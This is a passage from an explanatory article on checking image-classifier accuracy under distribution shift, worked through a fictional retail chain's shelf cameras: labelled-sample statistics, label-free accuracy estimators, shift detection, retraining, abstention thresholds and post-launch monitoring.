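±1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

At 90% accuracy, the margin of error is 5.9 points with 100 labeled images and 2.9 points with 400. Halving the margin requires four times as many labels, so a margin of one point would require about 3,460 labels.

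Images from the same camera are usually not independent, because they show the same shelf from the same angle. Suppose the chain has several hundred cameras and labels 20 images from each of 20 cameras. If results from the same camera have a correlation of 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The 400 images are worth about 138 independent ones, and the margin rises from 2.9 points to 5.0. It is better to take one image from each of many cameras, at random times.

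The chain does this, with 20 images from each store. The classifier gets 308 of the 400 right (77%, with a margin of 4.1 points). That is clearly below 90%, so the chain can't use the classifier as it is. The chain can decide this without knowing how much of the 19-point drop comes from distribution shift and how much from harder pictures, although that will matter when it looks for a remedy.

### When a good average hides a failure

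A classifier that is right 92% of the time in 19 stores and 52% of the time in the twentieth has an average accuracy of 90%. With 20 test images per store, the bad store would probably stand out, with about 10 correct answers compared with about 18 at the others. A store at 80% would be much harder to spot, because a store with a true accuracy of 92% has a 7% chance of 16 or fewer correct answers. Among 19 such stores, about one would look that bad by luck. Small samples are useful for choosing which stores need more labels. The chain should then judge those stores on the newly labeled images only.

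Rare categories have the same problem. A category that makes up 1% of the images will appear about four times in a random sample of 400. Even 30 correct answers out of 30 are compatible with an error rate of almost 10%. The chain can add extra images of rare products, as long as it weights the categories by their real frequencies when it calculates overall accuracy.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) derives how the number of target labels grows when every class needs its own guarantee. The guarantee is for *prediction sets*, lists of classes that should include the right one with a chosen probability. For *K* classes and a tolerance of *ε*, the number of labels grows in proportion to *K* log *K* ÷ *ε*², so going from 10 categories to 40 at the same tolerance takes about 6.4 times as many. This assumes that one can choose images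 by class, and finding rare classes in a random stream takes extra labelling. The paper's experiments used action recognition, but the formula doesn't depend on the kind of data.

Prediction sets can also be reliable on average but unreliable for some groups of images. In one test in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026), the standard method's sets included the right class 90.0% of the time overall, but only 44.3% of the time in the worst of three groups. One of the paper's methods raised the worst group's figure to 85.9%, but its sets averaged 3.7 classes instead of 1.9.

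Someone who wants to find failures rather than estimate accuracy can do better than a random sample. Wei and colleagues applied synthetic damage to each picture and ranked the pictures by the average probability the classifier still gave the right class. The 20% with the lowest averages included 67% of the pictures that the classifier later got wrong when they were photographed from a screen under mild conditions, and 45% of those it got wrong when they were photographed from a print. A random sample of the same size would include about 20% of the failures. The chain could use this ranking to choose which products to try first under a store camera, but the error rate in that sample would greatly overstate the overall error rate.

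### Estimating accuracy without labels

A company may want to estimate a classifier's accuracy in a new setting before it pays for labels. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proved that no method can do this correctly for every kind of shift. Suppose a classifier labels squat products as jars and all others as bottles. All jars look squat, and so does one bottle in five. The catalogue has equal numbers of jars and bottles, so the classifier is right 90% of the time there. In the stores, 84% of the products look squat.

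One explanation is that jars and bottles look as they did in the catalogue but jars now make up 80% of the products, in which case accuracy is 96%. Another is that squat products have become more common but five in six of them are still jars, in which case accuracy is 86%. The unlabelled images fit both explanations equally well, so any estimate of accuracy depends on an assumption about what changed.

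One simple estimate uses the classifier's *confidence*, which is the probability it gives to its chosen class. Average confidence is usually higher than accuracy. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, therefore used the *difference of confidences*:

estimated target accuracy = source accuracy − (average source confidence − average target confidence).

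If the chain's classifier has an average confidence of 98% on catalogue photos and 90% on camera images, the 8-point drop is subtracted from its 96% accuracy on catalogue photos, giving an estimated accuracy of 88% on camera images. This assumes that the classifier is equally overconfident in both domains. A second version uses artificially damaged images to estimate how many points of accuracy the classifier loses for each point of confidence it loses.

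Guillory and colleagues tested 12 ImageNet networks on natural shifts such as ImageNetV2 and sketches. Assuming no loss of accuracy gave predictions that were off by 23 points on average, compared with 7.2 for the simple formula and 5.0 for the learned version. The method works badly when a classifier is confidently wrong. On ImageNet-A's deliberately hard photographs, the learned version was off by 38.9 points.

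*Average thresholded confidence*, from Garg and colleagues, instead counts the images on which the classifier has low confidence. The chain's classifier gets 4% of catalogue photos wrong, so the method finds the confidence level that 4% of those photos fall below, say 0.62. If 15% of camera images fall below 0.62, the estimated accuracy is 85%. On natural shifts from ImageNet, the best version had an average error of 0.8 points, compared with 5.8 for the difference of confidences. But the error was between 6.6 and 18.3 points when the target images showed varieties of a class missing from the training data. In a store, new packaging or a new brand could have a similar effect.

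Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, based their estimate on how often different networks give the same answer:

1. Take several networks trained on the source domain. For each pair, measure how often they agree on held-out source images and on target images.
2. Convert these rates to the probit scale and fit a straight line that predicts target agreement from source agreement.
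3. Use the same line to predict target accuracy from source accuracy.

If the line has a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.5, the chain's source accuracy of 96% becomes 1.75 on the probit scale. The prediction is 0.9 × 1.75 − 0.5 ≈ 1.08, which converts back to an accuracy of 86%. In many tests, agreement and accuracy followed nearly the same line, though there is no obvious reason why they should.

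If the agreement rates don't lie close to a line, accuracy probably doesn't either, which is a warning that this method may be unreliable. The line explained more than 97% of the variation in agreement on six shifts, but only 42% on wildlife images from new cameras and 23% on tumour images from a new hospital. The table gives each method's average error, in percentage points, in Baek and colleagues' tests, which used the simple version of the difference of confidences.

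| Target images | Difference of confidences | Thresholded confidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 11.5 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Later satellite images | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Cells in new experimental batches | 0.8 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Wildlife at new cameras | 5.0 | 12.1 | 5.0 |
| Tumours at a new hospital | 13.6 | 11.9 | 5.5 |

### The same methods with pretrained backbones

Most of those networks were trained in full. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested the methods on linear probes that all used frozen CLIP features. Such probes can make very similar mistakes. When they differed only in the order or choice of training images, they agreed too often on target images, so the methods overestimated accuracy. Starting each probe from different random weights mostly solved this.

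The next table gives the errors as a percentage of the true accuracy, so an error of 10% at a true accuracy of 70% is seven percentage points.

| Target images | Difference of confidences | Thresholded confidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home (average of four results) | 44.4% | 46.1% | 11.9% |
| ImageNetV2 | 8.4% | 3.0% | 8.4% |
| Later satellite images | 8.8% | 12.2% | 7.3% |
| Wildlife at new cameras | 69.6% | 37.3% | 25.3% |
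| Tumours at a new hospital | 8.9% | 6.5% | 6.4% |
| ImageNet with added noise | 42.7% | 13.2% | 47.3% |

Office-Home, which contains product photos and ordinary photos, is the closest of these to the chain's problem. Agreement did best there, but its 11.9% error still amounts to about nine percentage points when the true accuracy is 77%. These figures may be too pessimistic for a classifier anyone would consider using, because the researchers included probes they had stopped training early, and Baek and colleagues found that thresholded confidence was least reliable for weak models. The agreement method's warning sign worked for the noisy images, where the fit was poor.

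Some methods only try to rank classifiers, which is easier than estimating their accuracy. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 scores. On ImageNetV2, thresholded confidence ranked a collection of models that included CLIP almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.99). On tumour images from a new hospital, the correlation between thresholded confidence and accuracy was only 0.11 across 45 models. The nuclear norm, a score that is high when a classifier's predictions are both confident and spread over many classes, reached 0.77. It became less reliable when the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as common as the most common one, and store shelves are often more uneven than that.

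Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026), in *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*, ranked six models for detecting pneumonia in X-rays from a new hospital. They grouped the unlabelled X-rays by predicted probability and checked whether each group seemed to contain mostly one class. With small classifiers trained on each model's features, the ranking had a correlation of 0.943 with the true ranking, meaning it swapped only two adjacent models. Ranking the models by their results on source images did equally well or better in two of three tests. The unlabelled method helped most when there were few labelled source images. But they used target labels to give both domains the same share of pneumonia cases, which a hospital without labels could not do.

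Performance estimates for each class would help reveal failures that an average hides. Classifiers tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, so Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) adjust confidence separately for each class in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*. They report 43% lower estimation error on real-world classification tasks. The adjustments come from source images, so they can still be wrong if a class changes in the new setting.

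In the invented case, the three estimates were 88%, 85% and 86%, and the labelled sample gave 77%. The agreement between the estimates is only weak evidence that they are accurate, because they all rely on classifiers trained on the same catalogue. If a new package makes those classifiers confident in the same wrong answer, all three estimates will be too high. Estimates of 60% could still have saved the chain some work, because it could have looked for a better classifier before labelling anything.

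### Detecting a shift and detecting a loss

A domain classifier can show that new images differ from old ones, but the difference may be harmless. Suppose the chain uses a domain classifier to tell this month's camera images from last month's, and it is right on 51% of 100,000 test images. That is more than six standard errors above chance, so the difference is real, but it could come from a new light bulb and have no effect on the image classifier's accuracy.

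The size of the difference does not reliably measure lost accuracy either. Guillory and colleagues used artificially damaged images to learn how accuracy falls as the distance between two sets of features grows. On other kinds of artificial damage, one such distance predicted accuracy to within 3.9 points on average, as well as the difference of confidences did. On natural shifts, that distance predicted accuracy less well than average confidence did, and predictions based on a domain classifier were hardly better than assuming no loss.

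A detector that uses only images will also miss a change in what the labels mean. If the chain moves oat drinks from "milk" to a new category called "plant-based drinks", the cartons look the same and the classifier is as confident as before, but every oat drink it labels as milk is now an error. Only someone who knows about the new categories can find these errors.

### Choosing a response

A new linear layer is usually the first remedy to try when a few images can be labelled, because it takes little effort and often recovers much of the lost accuracy. The chain labels another 1,200 camera images, 30 per category, which takes a little over three hours at ten seconds each. It trains a new layer on these and the catalogue photos, then tests it on the original 400 images, which it kept out of training. The new layer gets 364 right, or 91%, with a margin of error of 2.8 points.

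Adaptation without labels makes more sense when labelling requires an expert and unlabelled images are plentiful. *Progressive Subset Selection and Cascaded Consistency for Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation* (2026) improved on zero-shot CLIP on six datasets, most clearly where zero-shot accuracy was low, as with aircraft models and textures. Such methods often use provisional labels, which are less dependable when many classes are similar. A change in class frequencies can also make adaptation lower accuracy instead of raising it, so the user still needs a labelled test set.

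More varied training data is the better choice for someone who expects to add many sites and can't collect labels at each one. *Bias and Generalizability of Foundation Models across Datasets in Breast Mammography* (2025) found that F1 scores for diagnosis fell by up to 50% when researchers tested a classifier on datasets other than the one it was trained on. It also found that, for classifiers trained on pooled datasets, features from a backbone pretrained on mammograms gave F1 scores 9.7% higher than CLIP's and 13.3% higher than DINOv2's, in relative terms. A chain that plans to open hundreds of stores would similarly want training images from many kinds of camera and shelf, and should test the classifier on stores that supplied no training images.

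The classifier can also abstain, passing images to a person when its confidence is below a threshold. This works if most of its errors have low confidence and someone has time to check the images. But the shift may also make the confidence scores less reliable. *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2026) found that CLIP recognised objects in artistic renditions at least as well as before, while an existing method for estimating its uncertainty became much less reliable. The threshold, like the classifier, therefore needs testing on labelled target images.

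Sometimes the right decision is not to use the classifier. If a dangerous mistake must happen in fewer than one in 1,000 images, a test needs about 3,000 images without an error to show this with 95% confidence. A user who can't collect that many has no good evidence that the classifier is safe enough.

At one store, the new layer got only 11 of 20 images right. The chain labels 80 more images from that store, and the classifier gets 45 right, or 56%. Even with a margin of 11 points, that is well below the 80% limit. The store's cameras face glass freezer doors that reflect the ceiling lights. The managers leave this store out until someone has moved the cameras and repeated the test.

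For the other 19 stores, the managers set a confidence threshold that sends about 10% of the images to staff. They then test fresh images until the classifier has accepted 28 from each store. It gets 505 of the 532 right, or 95%, with a margin of error of 1.9 points. In every store, it gets at least 25 right. If its true accuracy in a store were 75%, it would do this only about 6% of the time. The managers decide to use the system in these 19 stores.

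### Monitoring after the launch

Accuracy can change after launch, so each week the chain labels 50 randomly chosen accepted images and investigates if the classifier got seven or more wrong. At 95% accuracy, this would cause a false alarm about once every 85 weeks. If accuracy fell to 80%, the chance of an alarm in the first week would be 90%. If it fell only to 90%, the chance in any one week would be 23%, so the chain also combines the results of several weeks. Eight weeks give 400 images and a margin of error of about two percentage points.

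Unlabelled images can supplement this check because every store produces them every day. The chain tracks average confidence, how often the classifier predicts each category, and how many images it passes to staff. An unusual change in one store is a reason to label more images there. Staff also correct the low-confidence images that the classifier passes to them, which provides training labels without extra labelling work. These corrections can't replace the random sample, because they would miss mistakes the classifier makes with high confidence.

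In December, many products arrive in festive packaging, and the share of images passed to staff rises from 10% to 22%. The weekly samples still show about 95% accuracy on accepted images. Wei and colleagues point out that a classifier can keep giving the right answer while its confidence falls below the threshold. Because staff now have more than twice as much checking to do, the chain adds labelled images of the new packaging to the training set.

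In March, the chain moves oat drinks to their new category. These drinks make up 4% of the images, so the change would lower accuracy by only about four points, and the weekly check would probably take several weeks to detect it. The chain therefore updates the labels and tests the affected products whenever the list of categories changes.
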